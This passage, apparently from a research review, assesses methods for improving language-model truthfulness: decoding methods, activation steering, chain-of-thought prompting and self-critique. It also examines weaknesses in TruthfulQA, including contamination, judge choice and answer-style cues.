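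The evidence against DoLa is still fairly good. In a separate sweep, all seven layer settings scored between 58% and 60%, against about 61% for greedy decoding, and DoLa had already shown almost no effect on the base version of this model in the tests across model families. The evidence against ITI is weaker, partly because Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas the original setting was 15, though the scales may differ. Sun also doesn't specify which labels were used to find ITI's directions. If they came from HaluEval, as for the trained adapters, this was a test of transfer rather than a repeat of the original experiment.

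Other tests of ITI on tuned models gave mixed results. The TruthFlow paper reports only a small gain on this model, while the *IDEEA* paper reports a larger average gain across six chat models.

### Overlap and the choice of judge

The results on data overlap contradict each other. When TRACE-LD's training data included 27% of the TruthfulQA questions, it scored 7.5 points above greedy decoding, but only 1 point above when trained on HaluEval. Sun attributes the difference to contamination, meaning the adapter had partly memorised the test. In a second experiment with the same 27% overlap, TRACE-LD scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding, but 1.5 points above when trained on HaluEval. Sun takes this as a sign of contamination too, but memorised answers should raise a score. The scores in the second experiment suggest a test of 200 questions, which would make the 3-point difference only six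 answers. Both the size and the direction of the contamination effect are therefore unclear.

The choice of judge had a clearer effect:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default instructions | 59 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions with a rubric | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 |

Changing the judge's instructions raised greedy decoding's score by 24 points and moved TRACE-LD from slightly better than greedy decoding to far worse. The published scores for DoLa and ITI seem to come only from the judge with the original instructions. Their deficits of 1 and 3 points could easily become gains under a different judge.

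Answer style also affected TRACE-LD's lead, which shrank from 1 point to 0.5 among answers of similar length and became a 2.2-point deficit when Sun left out refusals.

### Reasoning before answering

Two prompting methods, chain-of-thought and self-critique, did better. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-critique, it drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. Neither method needs labels or access to the model's activations.

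| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Greedy decoding | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| | Chain of thought | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| | Self-critique | 64.1 | 37.0 | 75.3 |
| | TRACE-LD | 59.1 | 30.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy decoding | 76.1 | 39.0 | 62.8 |
| | Chain of thought | 75.5 | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| | Self-critique | 82.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
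| | TRACE-LD | 80.0 | 38.5 | 62.0 |

Chain of thought improved five of the six scores, and its gains on TriviaQA were 5.6 and 16 points. Neither DoLa nor ITI gained much more than 2 points on TriviaQA when Chen and colleagues tested them on LLaMA-2-chat. Chain of thought's very large gains on HaluEval make sense if many HaluEval questions need two facts, as those taken from HotpotQA do, because writing down the first fact helps the model find the second.

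Whether the model reasons before or after answering seems to matter more than the extra text. A version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences scored 75% on TruthfulQA, with answers less than half as long as under greedy decoding. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%. But Sun checked the effect of length only on TruthfulQA. If the TriviaQA scoring accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, a longer reply is more likely to be marked correct.

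Llama's TruthfulQA gain from chain of thought is also uncertain, because the 73.0% score comes from only 200 questions. Self-critique scored 73.5% on a sample of that size, a gain of 12.5 points, but gained only 3.1 points on all 817 questions. Both gains amount to about 25 more good answers, so either self-critique produced no net gain on the other 617 questions or the two tests differed in some other way. Nobody has reported chain of thought results on the full set, where the gain might also be smaller.

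Both methods also take more computation than applying a stored steering vector. Chain of thought generates extra tokens for every question, and self-critique needs a second pass.

### Steering papers that still report gains

Several steering papers from 2026 still report improvements on TruthfulQA. Skifstad, Yang and Chou tested ITI and their own method, A-LQR, on seven models in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. A-LQR first measures how far the current activation *z* already extends along the truthfulness direction *v*, then adds

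$$u = (\beta^* - v^\top z)\,K v$$

where β\* is a target value and *K* is a matrix, computed in advance, that accounts for how later layers will transform the shift. Unlike ITI's fixed shift, this gives no push to an activation at the target and a push back to one beyond it.

| Model | True\*Info: unmodified | ITI | A-LQR | MMLU: unmodified | ITI | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 | 45.8 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 34.3 | 29.8 |
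| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 | 43.9 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 | 40.1 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 75.4 |

These are almost certainly base models, because the paper adds "Instruct" to the names of the models in its jailbreaking tests but not to these. The results therefore don't contradict those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ITI helped four models and hurt three, with an average gain of 2 points, which suggests that it has lost much of its effect even on newer base models. It did not lower MMLU. A-LQR produced far larger gains, but it lowered MMLU by over 7 points on the two largest models.

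Skifstad and colleagues built the directions from TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice answers and do not mention holding any questions out for testing. An average over thousands of answers can retain little about any single one, so this overlap probably inflates the scores only slightly. Tuning each method on the same questions used to score it is a more serious problem. Some of the table's rows also look like copying errors, because two other steering methods have scores on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B that match to the second decimal, including their margins of error.

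Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same models, which they explicitly call base models, in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*. Their method addresses cases where true and false answers differ but the difference of means misses it. Suppose that one number in the activations is always 0 for false answers and is −1 or 1 equally often for true ones. Both averages are 0, so their difference is too. If a function first shrinks negative values to 0.7 of their size, the average for true answers becomes 0.15, while the average for false answers stays at 0. They multiply the activations by a large random matrix, apply such a function, add the difference of means to the transformed activations and convert the result back.

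With their method, True\*Info rose from 38.5% to 42.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9% to 39.1% for Llama-3-8B. They used only 81 questions, some of them to build the direction. The unsteered models' percentages of true answers are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test questions and a standard error of 7 or 8 points. With so few questions, and with the reported scores being the best of 11 steering strengths, gains of about 4 points are very weak evidence that the method helps.

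### A direction from elsewhere

The most careful recent steering test on tuned models measures transfer to TruthfulQA rather than from it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) took directions from other data and tried one of them on TruthfulQA, using Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. For each model, Raj averaged the activation differences across 900 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair invented facts or accepted a false premise, and chose the layer on separate examples. Raj limited the steering strength to keep the estimated loss on three general benchmarks, including MMLU, within 3 points, and then froze all settings.

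On 150 two-choice TruthfulQA questions, steering away from hallucination raised the average probability of the true answer by 9.2 points for Llama 2, 5.1 for Mistral and 4.2 for Llama 3.1. For Qwen2.5, it fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. This is good evidence that a direction learned elsewhere can affect TruthfulQA performance. But this average probability, like MC2, can rise without changing which answers the model prefers.

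The effect disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Raj gave each model 24 prompts, and a judge that didn't know which answers came from steered models rated hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so pushing the models away from hallucination did not reduce it. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings. Steering also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the protected benchmarks, by an average of 10 points across all seven behaviours in the study and both directions. With only 64 problems per test, though, just a quarter of the individual results clearly showed a loss.

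### Guessing the answers without the question

Part of the problem is TruthfulQA itself. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. One weakness is that several false options are often paraphrases of each other. If two options are both versions of "breaking a mirror brings bad luck", neither can be the only correct answer, so the option unlike the others is a good guess.

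Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, matched in form and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested did better on two choices than on the full list. They infer that models had not exploited the extra options much and that older results are probably valid. The result supports that inference but doesn't settle it, because guessing alone scores higher with two options. The odd-one-out trick matters little for DoLa and ITI anyway, because MC1's options never appear together in the prompt.

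Cues within a single answer are a bigger worry. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers in the two-choice version open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that true answers also hedge more and run longer. A simple classifier given only six such features, without the question, gets 68.9% right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, reached 83% by fine-tuning a small language model on the answers alone. That figure may not all come from style, because a language model can recognise a claim about seven years of bad luck as a myth without the question, which the six-feature classifier can't do.

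These cues could affect steering twice, since the same answers often supply both the direction and the test. A shift that makes "No" a more likely first word would raise MC1 on TruthfulQA without helping on a trivia question. *Judging by the Cover* reports a related experiment on 131 questions whose false answers carry the cues that usually mark true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these questions after training on TruthfulQA, well below chance, and 45.0% after training on a cleaned subset of 476 pairs. Rebuilding ITI's directions from this subset would show how much they depend on the same cues. HaluEval isn't a clean alternative, because the length of its answers is an even stronger cue.

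Written answers avoid these shortcuts but need a judge. Chandak and colleagues recommend giving the judge a reference answer and asking only whether the response matches it. On maths problems that a program can check, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the program (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge with 671 billion parameters and no reference reached 0.72, and multiple-choice scores reached 0.26. Their human-rated tests did not include TruthfulQA, but its lists of true and false answers would suit this approach.

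High scores on TruthfulQA may also reflect post-training aimed at the benchmark. Evans and colleagues note that developers may use the dataset, or questions inspired by it, as a target. They also found that chat models score much higher on it than base models of similar general ability. This difference supports Sun's suggestion that post-training already provides much of the benefit of the older methods, although some of the improvement may be specific to TruthfulQA-style questions.

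### Larger models

All the decoding and steering results in this section come from open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, whose activations outside researchers usually can't read or change. Sun's only result at 70 billion parameters is a 13-point gain from self-critique. TruthfulQA would probably be a poor test for the strongest models anyway, since Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was close to human performance on the two-choice version.
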